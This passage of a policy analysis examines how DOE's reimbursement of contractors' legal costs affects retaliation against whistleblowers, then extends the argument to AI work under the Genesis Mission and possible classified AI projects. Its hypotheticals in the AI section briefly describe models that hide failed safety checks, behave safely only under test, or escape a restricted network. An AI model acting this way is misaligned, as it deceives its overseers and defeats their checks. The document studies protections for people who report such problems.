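Before 2016, contractors had good reason to expect repayment. Officials told GAO that they provisionally reimbursed legal costs in most cases, and the Inspector General found whistleblower settlements that DOE had paid for without documented review.

Contractors had also come to rely on DOE's permission to settle as a sign that they would be repaid. Before DOE issued its revised legal management rules in 2013, several commenters objected to a statement that permission did not mean repayment. They said this departed from longstanding practice. DOE acknowledged that officials had sometimes decided both questions at once, but it kept the statement because a contractor asking to settle has "superior knowledge" of the facts, some of which may come out later.

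A careful company should now be less confident that DOE will repay its legal costs. DOE's 2016 guidance made clear that a contractor is not necessarily entitled to repayment even if it wins, according to FEDweek, a news service for federal employees. Bechtel's loss of $500,000 in defence costs showed that DOE would go to court over repayment. But no audit has checked whether officers have followed the 2016 instructions, so contractors may still expect DOE to pay most of the time.

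There is better evidence that contractors' lawyers plan around the cost rules. While DOE was drafting the 2013 rules, some commenters warned that contractors would submit "highly inflated" estimates if they needed approval to exceed a legal budget, and DOE decided to require only advance notice. After the stricter rule for section 4712 complaints took effect, the law firm McCarter & English's *Whistleblower Expenses Not Allowable* advised contractors to work out before settling whether they could recover their defence costs, and to consider whether they could structure the settlement to improve their chances.

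This advice concerns an existing case. A lawyer negotiating a settlement knows the cost rules, but a manager angry with an engineer may never have heard of them.

### How likely a sanction is

The step about sanctions has the strongest support, at least for fines. DOE proposed two fines for retaliation in the 20 years before GAO's audit, and one more is known since then.

Fee cuts are harder to judge. When DOE proposed its new rule on nuclear safety fines in 2016, a commenter argued that fines were unnecessary because DOE could already cut the fee of a contractor whose employees were afraid. DOE replied that a fee cut might be enough in some cases, but that fines might still be needed to deter retaliation. No fee cut tied to retaliation has become public. But officials may have lowered a contractor's score for retaliation without saying so, so the 1 percent in the table could be too low.

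The less likely a fine is, the larger it must be to make up for reimbursement. If a contractor that retaliates has a 2 percent chance of being fined, the fine would have to be about $30 million to add as much to the expected cost of retaliating as a $600,000 legal bill. That is ten times the laboratory's annual fee. If DOE fined half of the contractors that retaliated, a fine of $1.2 million would be enough.

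Frequent small penalties may also work better than the formula implies. The formula treats a 2 percent chance of losing $100,000 as equal to a certain loss of $2,000, but research on crime has generally found that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity. Companies deciding whether to dismiss someone may not respond to penalties as individual offenders do, but a manager could easily ignore a 2 percent risk altogether.

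Refusing reimbursement has the practical advantage that DOE does not need to open an enforcement action, because the contracting officer already has to decide who pays for each case. The amount at stake also grows with what the contractor spends contesting the case.

### Who can afford a long case

At the 2000 hearing, Representative Richard Burr gave one of the clearest examples of unequal resources, a case brought by Randall Walli, a worker at Hanford. Labor Department investigators had ruled for Walli, and Burr said the contractor, Fluor Hanford, appealed although it knew it would lose, then settled the night before the trial. He said fighting Walli and his colleagues cost taxpayers more than $200,000 over three years.

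Representative Diana DeGette gave a figure of over $500,000 for the Hanford pipefitters' dispute. She also described Joe Gutierrez, an assessor at Los Alamos who had revealed that one facility had no radioactive monitoring records. He had run up $50,000 in his own legal fees. Burr and DeGette spoke in opening statements, before the contractors' witnesses had testified, and Burr did not explain how he knew what Fluor expected.

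Even so, reimbursement leaves a contractor in a better financial position than an employee like Gutierrez. A contractor that spends $300,000 and gets it all back has lost no money, whereas an employee who spends $50,000 may have lost a year's savings. The employee can recover his fees only if he wins, and only at the end of the case, while the contractor can receive provisional reimbursement as its bills arrive.

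Delay burdens the contractor too, because back pay grows every month and managers spend time giving evidence instead of running the site. But DOE may also reimburse those expenses. An employee whose lawyer takes a share of the award may pay nothing during the case, but if the contractor dismissed him, he has to live without his salary. A long case is therefore usually harder on a dismissed employee than on the contractor.

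### From cheap retaliation to unreported hazards

The last step of the argument is the weakest. Employees at some sites are clearly afraid. The Project on Government Oversight quoted one contractor employee who told GAO, "They will make an example of anyone who challenges them." Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, quoted GAO's conclusion in *DOE Fails to Protect Whistleblowers* (2016) that DOE's reluctance to hold contractors accountable "may diminish" employees' confidence in the official routes.

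GAO was writing there about penalties, not legal bills, and it inferred the effect on confidence without testing it. An employee may know that a colleague lost his job and spent three years in litigation, but not who paid the company's lawyers. Bliley thought employees do find out that DOE is helping the contractor, and conclude that reporting a violation leads to punishment. That is plausible at Hanford, where the press covered the payments, but less so at a site whose cases never made the news.

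Other pressures also keep people quiet. DeGette said Gutierrez had apparently broken a University of California code that required him to "exhibit loyalty" in matters affecting the university and the laboratory. A rule like that could discourage an employee from reporting a problem even if the university paid all its own legal costs. If DOE stopped reimbursing contractors, employees might not speak up more until they had seen colleagues do so safely, which could take years.

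### Contractors that did nothing wrong

Some employees who complain of retaliation lost their jobs for good reasons. A contractor that defends itself against a false claim has done what DOE would want, and making it pay for that defense seems unfair.

The objection also matters for deterrence, because the incentive not to retaliate depends on how much more it costs to retaliate than to behave lawfully, and a ban on all reimbursement raises both costs. Suppose that one lawful dismissal in ten leads to a retaliation complaint, and that the laboratory spends $300,000 defeating it. If DOE repaid nothing, each lawful dismissal would cost the laboratory an average of $30,000 in legal expenses. The table combines this cost with the earlier figures for retaliation.

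| DOE's practice | Expected cost of retaliating | Expected cost of a lawful dismissal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repays every contractor | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 |
| Repays no contractor | $125,000 | $30,000 | $95,000 |
| Refuses only contractors that retaliated, and makes no mistakes | $125,000 | $0 | $125,000 |
| Tries to do the same, but repays half of those that retaliated and refuses a fifth of the others | $65,000 | $6,000 | $59,000 |

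On these numbers, accurate case-by-case decisions deter retaliation better than a complete ban on reimbursement. Careless decisions deter it less than a ban, and reimbursing contractors without any review hardly deters it at all. DOE already has a case-by-case rule, so deterrence depends on how well its officers apply it.

A complete ban could also lead the laboratory to avoid the $30,000 by never dismissing anyone who had raised a concern, including an operator whose work had become dangerous. The laboratory could also avoid hiring people who seemed likely to complain.

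### The price of contracts

Bechtel argued in its lawsuit that companies might refuse this kind of work if DOE stopped carrying the risk. Others might take the work but charge more.

DOE has accepted a similar argument before. In 2011 it proposed closer control of lawsuits handled by retrospective insurers, whose premiums are adjusted afterwards based on the claims they paid. Many commenters warned that premiums would rise or that insurers would stop offering the policies. In the 2013 final rule, DOE dropped the requirements for staffing plans and engagement letters but still required permission for the larger settlements. That dispute was about paperwork, which would matter less to a company than DOE refusing to reimburse a $600,000 case.

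The amount is still small beside a laboratory's budget. If the hypothetical laboratory faced one $600,000 case every five years, its average cost would be $120,000 a year, or 4 percent of its fee and about 0.1 percent of its $100 million in annual spending. DOE could add $120,000 to the annual fee instead of reimbursing each case, at the same average cost. The contractor could then keep the extra money by not retaliating. A small subcontractor would have more trouble covering its own costs, because a single case could wipe out several years' profit.

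Insurance could help with that. A clause in the Department of Energy's *Deviation Text Part 931 and 952 Track Changes* (2026) lets contractors insure themselves, at their own expense, against costs that DOE will not repay. The clause applies to DOE's large cost-reimbursement contracts other than management and operating contracts. Insurance would bring back some moral hazard, but an insurer can limit this by raising premiums after a claim, requiring a deductible, or refusing to cover deliberate wrongdoing.

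It is hard to tell whether bidders would leave. By 2016 most operators had accepted the stricter section 4712 cost rule, but employees had made only one complaint under it, so it had cost the operators almost nothing. The agencies that wrote the rule could not estimate its effect either, and acknowledged in the Federal Register in 2014 that they had no data on how many contracts led to a whistleblower complaint and then to a penalty or an order.

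### Losing the contract

A contractor may worry more about losing the site than about a legal bill. That risk belongs under reputational loss in the formula, and the $20,000 in the example could be far too low. A five-year extension would be worth $15 million in fee to the hypothetical laboratory. If a retaliation case raised the chance of losing the extension by 4 percentage points, the expected loss would be $600,000, as much as the entire legal bill.

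There is little sign that DOE treats retaliation this way. It rarely replaces an operator. In 2024, seven years after DOE ordered it to rehire Sandra Black, Savannah River Nuclear Solutions was still running its site, and it earned 95 percent of its available fee for that year. Fear of losing the contract can also encourage retaliation, because a company that wants an extension needs to meet its deadlines and an engineer who reports a faulty valve may delay the work.

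### Managers who don't pay the bill

The decision to retaliate is made by a supervisor, perhaps out of anger or embarrassment, and the legal bill will not come out of the supervisor's salary whether or not the department reimburses the company. This limits what any financial penalty on the company, including a fine, can achieve.

But the company decides how much freedom supervisors have. It can require a lawyer to approve the dismissal of anyone who has recently raised a concern, or take retaliation into account when it sets bonuses. Those controls cost money and annoy managers, and a company that expects to pay for its own cases has more reason to introduce them. Senior people are also sometimes directly involved. In Black's case, human resources prepared the dismissal papers on the instructions of the company's president.

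A fine or an unreimbursed legal bill would not affect a federal official who told a contractor to get rid of someone. A commenter raised the possibility of such an instruction in 2016. DOE replied that it knew of no case in which one of its employees had caused or contributed to a contractor's retaliation, and that its enforcement policy already covered violations to which DOE had contributed.

### Settling early

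The bar in 42 U.S.C. 5853 starts too late to give contractors much reason to settle in the first month. If the officer approves the costs, a contractor that settles the day before the final decision gets back the same share of its spending as one that settles immediately. This weakens another defence of the current system, which is that the bar already encourages contractors to settle.

DeGette said at the 2000 hearing that contractors had learned to settle Labor Department cases just before an adverse determination, with DOE paying the bills. The 2005 law later made the timing of a settlement even more important. DOE's 2016 test for settlements should have made this tactic less attractive.

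Contractors have argued that strict rules discourage settlement. The company running Y-12, DOE's weapons plant in Tennessee, was the only one to comment on the first version of the section 4712 cost rule, according to Mondaq's *Final Rule on Whistleblower Related Legal Costs Shows It Pays*. It objected that the rule "effectively prohibits settlement" and forced contractors to finance their own defence even when settling would be cheaper. In July 2014 the agencies responded by adding the exception for claims with very little likelihood of success. The objection was reasonable, and the exception only partly addresses it.

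Cheap mediation would help both sides more than a change in the cost rules, but DOE has been moving away from it. In May 2025, DOE issued *Revisions to the Office of Hearings and Appeals Procedural Regulations* (2025), a rule to delete the passage in Part 708 that encourages the parties to try alternative dispute resolution, such as mediation. DOE called the passage unnecessary. It later postponed the deletion to 13 August 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *DOE Delays Change to Contractor Whistleblower Complaint Procedures* (2025). Contractors and employees could still agree to mediate without the passage.

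### Proposals to stop or share the payments

Bliley said DOE had proposed in 1995, 1998 and 1999 that taxpayers not cover a contractor's legal bill when the employee's claim had merit. None of these proposals had become final by the time of the hearing. He quoted a memo in which DOE's lawyers explained, "There is no one championing movement on this rule."

That October, DOE finalized a rule adopting the case-by-case cost principle instead of the contract clause it had first proposed. In the Federal Register notice, DOE explained that it made the change partly because of its experience with "a few high profile whistleblower actions" and the practice of other agencies, and that it preferred to give contracting officers more flexibility. The two proposals drew seven sets of comments in total.

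Congress limited reimbursement in 2005, and the 2016 bill that Senator Edward Markey backed would have gone further. A complete ban would make contractors that behaved lawfully pay their own legal costs. It would also weaken DOE's control over lawsuits, because contractors follow its legal management rules largely to be reimbursed. DOE defended that control in 2013 partly on the ground that lawsuits against contractors can affect its own reputation and legal position.

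Narrower changes could avoid most of these problems:

- **Apply the section 4712 rule to every retaliation case.** A contractor would pay for its whole defence if DOE, the Labor Department or a court ruled against it. The employee's choice of procedure would no longer affect the contractor's bill, but the Y-12 company's objection about plausible claims would apply to many more settlements.
- **Start the existing bar earlier.** In Part 708 cases, DOE could refuse to pay for legal work after the administrative judge's initial decision. The contractor would have to decide whether its appeal was worth its own money, and could recover the cost if it won.
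- **Hold back payment until the end.** This would take away the contractor's advantage in a long case without changing who finally pays. Large contractors could manage it easily, but some subcontractors could not.
- **Pay the employee's lawyer as the case goes along.** DOE could cover both sides' reasonable fees on the same terms, and recover the employee's share if the claim turned out to be dishonest.

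Helping employees with fees would most help the 22 people in GAO's sample of 30 who seemed to have no lawyer. By itself it would not change the contractor's incentive much, but it would have a much larger effect if DOE also refused to repay contractors that retaliated. In the example, if fee help doubled the share of employees who brought a case to two in five, the expected cost of retaliating would rise from about $5,000 to $10,000 if DOE still repaid everything, and from $125,000 to $250,000 if it refused.

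### What nobody has measured

No known study compares how often contractors retaliate with and without reimbursement. The numbers in this section show how the incentive works, but not how many employees would have kept their jobs under a different rule.

A researcher could compare contractors before and after DOE's August 2016 letter, or compare contracts that included the section 4712 clause in 2016 with those that did not. But DOE's hearings office handles too few Part 708 cases a year to reveal anything but a very large effect. Sites also differ in their work, managers and history, so a difference between Hanford and Los Alamos might have nothing to do with reimbursement.

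The number of complaints would be a poor measure of retaliation, since a stricter rule might reduce retaliation while making employees more willing to report it. A better study would ask employees the same questions each year about whether they feel able to raise concerns, and compare their answers with what DOE repaid each contractor. Diane LoFaro, who helped lead GAO's audit, said in the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say* that DOE, not the contractors, should assess the contractors' cultures. The study would also need DOE to publish its payments case by case, starting with the cost of each side's lawyers and whether the officer approved it.

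## How the same arrangement would treat dissenters in government AI work

DOE does much of its AI work with private companies, under agreements that differ from its laboratory operating contracts. If a laboratory punished an employee for reporting an unsafe AI system, DOE could reimburse the laboratory's legal costs under the same rules as in a nuclear case. An AI company working with DOE would usually pay its own lawyers, but its employees may have no federal protection against retaliation. If the government hired a contractor to run a secret AI project on a government site, taxpayers could pay much of the contractor's legal bill.

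### The Genesis Mission and its agreements

DOE's main AI programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. It combines the laboratories' data and supercomputers with private companies' expertise to build AI models for science, energy and national security. All 17 national laboratories are involved, according to DOE's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026).

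In December 2025, DOE signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI (insideHPC, *Genesis Mission*, 2025). Some signatories already had projects with the laboratories, while others had only expressed interest, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*. Such memorandums normally record a plan to cooperate and involve no payment. Partners also contribute their own resources, and in July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that they had committed more than $800 million in support.

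Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the department wanted to avoid a long process and "make a business deal that works for industry and government", according to GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model* (2026).

DOE also funds Genesis projects through competitive awards, and it announced the first in July. A company that wins one signs an "other transaction" agreement, which is legally neither a procurement contract nor a grant. DOE's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) contains two versions. In one, DOE pays a set amount after it accepts each result, such as a finished AI model. In the other, DOE advances cash for the company's allowable costs.

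A laboratory that joins a project works under its existing contract. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract*, for example, has a clause for Genesis work and refers to a "bridge agreement" that DOE must approve. The cost rules described earlier therefore still apply to the laboratory's employees, even if they share an office with an AI company's staff.

| Agreement | How DOE pays | Who pays the employer's lawyers |
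|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's management and operating contract | Repays allowable costs, usually with a fee | Usually DOE |
| Genesis award with milestones | Set amount for each accepted result | The company |
| Genesis award with reimbursement | Advances cash for allowable costs, within a budget | Unsettled |
| Memorandum of understanding | Normally pays nothing | The company |

Part 719, DOE's rules on contractors' legal spending, excludes contracts under which DOE does not directly reimburse legal costs, such as fixed-price contracts. The milestone awards work much like these. Part 719 also defines a contractor as someone who supplies DOE with goods or services, so it probably does not cover either type of Genesis award unless DOE adds a clause requiring compliance. A company with a set payment can allow for the cost of lawsuits when it negotiates the price, but it cannot bill DOE for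 them afterwards.

Nobody has yet used the contractor-operated arrangement for a frontier AI project, one that develops the most capable models. The obvious precedent is the Manhattan Project, for which the University of California ran Los Alamos under contract. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme to develop AI that could match people at all mental tasks. It proposed long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The recommendation did not specify who would own the facilities or how the programme should treat staff who objected.

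### A laboratory employee who reports an unsafe AI system

Suppose a researcher at a DOE laboratory tests an AI model that plans chemistry experiments. She finds that its reports leave out failed safety checks and tells her manager. The laboratory fires her.

An AI dissenter at a DOE laboratory works for the contractor that runs it. If she brings a retaliation case, DOE can reimburse the contractor's legal costs under the same rules as if she had reported a radiation leak, including the stricter rule for section 4712 complaints.

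She first has to show that the law protects her report. Part 708 covers reports of a substantial and specific danger, and a report that a model omits failed checks on toxic chemicals should qualify. A warning that a future version might deceive its operators would be much harder to defend, because the contractor could call it speculation. DOE's hearings office judged reasonable belief strictly in the case of the altered weapons drawings.

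She might do better to report how the laboratory handled the tests. If managers told DOE that the model had passed when it had not, she could allege fraud. Part 708 protects reports of fraud regardless of how dangerous the model is.

Her protection also depends on whom she tells. Software engineers often report a flaw to the company that made the product, but an AI supplier is neither the researcher's employer nor a contractor above that employer, so Part 708 would not protect a report made only to the supplier. Section 4712's list of recipients, which the University of Southern Maine (2025) reproduces, includes Congress, inspectors general, courts and the employees of a contractor or subcontractor who are responsible for addressing misconduct. An AI supplier's safety team might count if the supplier was a subcontractor and the flaw involved misconduct, but a technical fault alone probably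 would not be enough.

DOE would also have trouble fining the laboratory, because its fines for retaliation cover only nuclear and worker safety. The fines could apply if the model ran equipment at a reactor or controlled a robot that might injure staff. They probably would not apply if the researcher had reported that a model gave users instructions for making a weapon, or that it had broken out of a restricted computer network during a test.

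DOE could still lower the contractor's annual performance score. The separate fee clause for safety and classified information is less useful here. If an AI system exposed classified data, DOE could cut the fee for the security failure, but that would not penalise the contractor for dismissing the person who noticed it.

### An AI company's employee working at a laboratory

Suppose an AI company sends an engineer to install its model at the laboratory. He tells laboratory staff that the company skipped some of the safety tests it had promised, and the company fires him.

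Under a milestone award, the company pays its own lawyers. Under a reimbursement award, it is less clear who pays. The Department of Energy's model agreement allows costs that are reasonable, belong to the project and meet the federal cost principles for that type of organisation, which for a company are normally the FAR's. The FAR bans reimbursing the legal costs of employers that lose section 4712 cases, but the ban would have no effect if the engineer could not bring a section 4712 complaint.

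The company would probably treat the lawyers' fees as overhead, the general costs it spreads across all its work. If the DOE project made up 1 percent of its business, DOE would bear about $6,000 of a $600,000 legal bill. If the company could charge the whole bill directly to the project, DOE could pay far more, but only within the project's budget.

Some AI companies may also work as the laboratory's subcontractors. If the subcontract is a fixed-price subscription, the company pays its own legal costs. If the subcontract reimburses legal costs, the company can pass them on to the laboratory, which can pass them on to DOE.

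The model agreement requires the company to indemnify the government against claims that result from the project, including legal fees, unless the government was at fault or the allowable cost rules cover the expense. If the engineer also sued DOE, the company might therefore have to pay for DOE's defence.

All this should discourage retaliation, but only if the engineer can bring a case. Section 4712 protects employees of contractors and grant recipients, and the model agreement is, by its own terms, neither a procurement contract nor a grant. The milestone version lists the main laws the company must follow, including those on discrimination, workplace safety and clean air, but it does not name section 4712 or Part 708. The company also acknowledges that it is subject to "all relevant" US laws, so an employee could argue that section 4712 still applies.

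If the company is instead a subcontractor of the laboratory, the engineer is in a stronger position, because laboratories must include the Part 708 commitment in their subcontracts. Two engineers doing the same work in the same building could therefore have different rights, depending on which agreements their employers signed.

The model agreement bars a company from making employees sign agreements that stop them from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to the authorities. The company's confidentiality policies must also preserve employees' right to tell an inspector general about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. These terms help the engineer make a report, but they don't stop the company from dismissing him afterwards.

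DOE has more freedom to drop an AI company than to replace a laboratory operator. Under the milestone version, either side can end the agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. A laboratory can also stop a company's work on its site if the company breaks safety or security rules. It is unclear whether dismissing the engineer would break those rules, unless the site's own safety requirements forbid retaliation.

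DOE also might not hear about the dispute. A laboratory needs DOE's permission for larger settlements, but a Genesis company can settle privately with its own money. The company must report serious injuries, hazard-control failures and incidents that could attract a lot of press attention, so it would probably have to report a lawsuit in the news but not a quiet settlement.

### A classified AI project run by a contractor

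Genesis awards are for unclassified research. A classified project would need a different agreement, and the government might choose the one it already uses for weapons laboratories.

Suppose the government builds a secure data centre and hires an AI company to run it. An engineer finds that the company's model follows its safety restrictions in tests but not in ordinary use. He objects to deploying it, and the company fires him.

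If DOE used a management and operating contract, Part 719 and DOE's cost rules would apply, and the contracting officer could reimburse much of the company's legal defence costs. Under a Genesis milestone award, the same company would normally pay for its own lawyers. Moving the work to a government site could therefore shift much of the legal bill from the company to the taxpayer.

The engineer's rights would depend on which agency the project served. Section 4712 excludes the intelligence agencies. It also does not protect an intelligence contractor's employee if the report relates to an intelligence activity or the employee learned the information while working for an intelligence agency. The Defense Department has its own contractor whistleblower law. Section 4712 does not exclude DOE as a whole, so it can cover an employee on an ordinary classified weapons project. But DOE's intelligence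 office is part of the intelligence community, so the exclusion would probably apply to work for that office.

Part 708 has no matching exclusion for intelligence work, so the engineer could probably still use it if a DOE contractor did the work at a DOE site and he had not improperly revealed classified information. But if he could not use section 4712, its stricter cost rule would not apply, and DOE could reimburse part of the contractor's defence costs even if the contractor lost. The exclusion was presumably meant to protect secrets, but here it could also save the contractor money.

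Another law, 50 U.S.C. 3234, forbids reprisals against intelligence contractors' employees who report wrongdoing through approved channels. It leaves enforcement to the President and does not address the employer's legal costs.

Secrecy also makes it harder to bring a case. The engineer could discuss the details only with people who have the right security clearance, which would rule out most lawyers. If he lost his clearance, he would lose access to the project, and the company might have no work to give him. The contracting officer would have to review the claim using a file that few colleagues could read.

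Fines for retaliation would have the same gap as at the laboratory. They would not cover the engineer's case, because his concern is about neither nuclear nor worker safety. DOE can, however, fine contractors for breaking its rules on classified information. A company could be fined if an objector revealed too much, but not for punishing one who followed the rules. The regulation on those security fines is among those DOE may let expire, along with Part 708.

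The next table applies the earlier example of a $600,000 defence, half of it spent before the final decision, to employers that lose their cases. The figures for the laboratory and the classified project are the most DOE could pay.

| Employer and complaint | DOE's share of the defence |
|---|---|
| Laboratory, Part 708 | $300,000 |
| Laboratory, section 4712 | $0 |
| AI company with a milestone award | $0 |
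| AI company with a reimbursement award, charged as overhead | About $6,000 |
| Operator of a classified DOE project, Part 708 | $300,000 |
| Operator of a project for an intelligence agency outside DOE | Depends on the contract |

### Where the comparison breaks down

Skilled AI engineers can usually find another job more easily than a radiation technician at Hanford, where the Department of Energy pays for most of the similar work nearby, so dismissal is less of a threat to them. This advantage would shrink if the government concentrated the most advanced AI work in one national programme, because an engineer dismissed from it might not find comparable work anywhere else.

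AI companies can also put pressure on employees through shares. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024. His refusal put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The sum at risk was more than three times the legal bill in the example, so rules on legal costs would not have removed the main pressure on him.

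In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the freedom to warn the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because those laws protect reports of lawbreaking, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal. An employee of a DOE laboratory is better off in this respect, because Part 708 protects reports of serious danger even if nobody has broken a law.

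Retaliation is hard to prove in both settings. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denied. Sayidali and colleagues argue that outsiders would find it very hard to establish whether such a firing was retaliation. Part 708 would at least put the heavier burden of proof on the employer.

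Large AI companies also have far more income from other customers than a company set up to run one laboratory. A $600,000 legal bill is a fifth of the hypothetical laboratory's fee, but 0.006 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year. Whether the government reimbursed the bill would hardly affect the larger company's budget. Its reputation among customers and job applicants may matter more, though secrecy would protect it from bad publicity about a classified project.

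Some companies have made promises to their staff, such as the one in Anthropic's 2024 safety policy to provide a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously. These promises could encourage people to speak up sooner than a federal complaint process would. But a company can change its policy, and an employee may not be able to enforce it. A government contract could oblige the company to keep its promise.

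Finally, nuclear safety has detailed standards that AI lacks. A technician can point to the limit on plutonium in a glovebox, while an AI engineer may have to argue from test results that experts interpret differently. Judges and contracting officers would therefore find it harder in AI cases to tell a serious warning from a technical disagreement.

### What the AI whistleblower bills would change

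Congress has considered a law to protect AI whistleblowers but has not passed one. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a serious danger, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Employees who proved retaliation could get their job back and double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

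Twenty-two groups have written to the committee responsible in favour of the bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

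Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Senator Edward Markey, who sponsored the 2005 limit on DOE's payments, joked about how many subpoenas the new majority would issue (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But the President is a Republican, and Crowell & Moring called the scope and timing of any new AI laws uncertain in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

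The bill does not address whether the government can reimburse an employer's legal costs. This would matter most at the laboratories, if the bill covers their operators. Complaints would go first to the Labor Department, where the 2005 ban on reimbursing legal work after a loss covers only cases under the Energy Reorganization Act. A laboratory that lost an AI case there could therefore keep asking DOE to pay for its appeals, as it can under the environmental laws, at least until a court ruled against it.

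California has gone further than Congress. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier model developers from retaliation if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A court can order a company that loses a case to pay the employee's legal fees. The law does not restrict what the company can charge to a federal contract.

SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic risk, but its definition of that term excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. An engineer who objected to how the military planned to use a model might therefore not be protected, while one who reported that the company had broken its published safety framework would have a better case.

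A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could also displace California's law. It would make developers of the largest models publish safety information, report incidents and undergo outside review. The office of one of its authors says it would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It is unclear what would happen to SB 53's whistleblower rules. Representative Jay Obernolte, who also co-sponsored the AI whistleblower bill, hoped for a hearing in November and a possible vote in December.

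### Contract terms that would change the incentive

DOE does not need to wait for Congress to change the incentive. It writes the model agreements and could add terms to new ones.

The simplest change would be to add DOE's Part 708 clause to every Genesis award. Engineers from AI companies would then have the same protection as the laboratory staff beside them, and a company that retaliated would still normally pay its own lawyers. The clause could deter some companies, since DOE uses other transactions to attract those that dislike government contracts and can earn their money elsewhere. It is unlikely to deter many, because the model agreement already requires disclosures about foreign ties, work in the United States, access for inspectors and an annual list of everyone on the project. A larger difficulty is that Part 708 may expire, so the clause would need to set out the procedure in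 full.

DOE could also define which AI concerns count as protected. The contract could list concealed test results, bypassed safeguards and a model acting outside its authorised limits, so that staff would no longer have to guess whether a judge would find the danger specific enough. It could also add the AI supplier's safety team to the people an employee may tell, though for classified work all recipients would need the right clearance. Protection only forbids punishing someone for the report, so managers could still reject an engineer's advice or discipline the engineer for unrelated reasons. Managers might still worry about how broadly the protection would apply, since engineers find faults in AI models every day and any bug report might count.

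For a contractor-run project, the contract could make the operator pay for its entire defence whenever it lost a retaliation case, whichever procedure the employee had used. This would remove the advantage that the intelligence exclusion might give a secret project. The term would still depend on employees winning rulings, which may be rare when most of the evidence is classified. Contractors could also object to having to pay for plausible but wrong claims, especially if the same rule applied to settlements. The term would work better on a small operator, or one set up only for the project, than on a large AI company that could easily afford the bill.

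A penalty linked to the contract's value would be harder for a large company to ignore. If a project had a $100 million fee and DOE tied 5 percent of it to how well the operator treats staff who raise safety concerns, the operator could lose $5 million without anyone having to prove that the concern involved nuclear or worker safety. But the officials who score the operator might also be responsible for delivering the model on time, and they would have the same trouble measuring staff's fear of speaking up that DOE has had at its nuclear sites. An independent assessor could set that part of the score, but would need access to a project that the government wants to keep secret.

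DOE could also threaten to suspend a company's access to the department's data and supercomputers. For a company with plenty of cash, that might matter more than the fee. But a suspension would also stop the work of everyone else on the project, including the laboratory's own researchers, so officials would probably hesitate to impose one, just as they hesitate to replace a laboratory's operator.

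In classified projects, the government could pay for independent lawyers with the necessary clearance to advise employees. Two such lawyers at $400,000 a year each would cost less than 0.1 percent of a $1 billion annual project budget. Some of that money would pay for advice to employees with weak claims, and taxpayers might fund both sides of a dispute. However, a lawyer who saw the evidence early could advise an employee to drop a weak claim before it became expensive. Without such a lawyer, the operator could have a government-funded legal team while the employee had no lawyer allowed to read the classified evidence.

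Finally, the agreement could forbid companies to cancel or withhold shares an employee has already earned because that employee made a protected report. That would address the pressure Kokotajlo faced, and the annual personnel list in the Genesis awards would show whom the rule covered. Companies would argue that DOE has no business regulating private pay, particularly when its project is a small part of their work. The rule would be easier to defend if it applied only to people on that list and let companies recover shares for proven misconduct.
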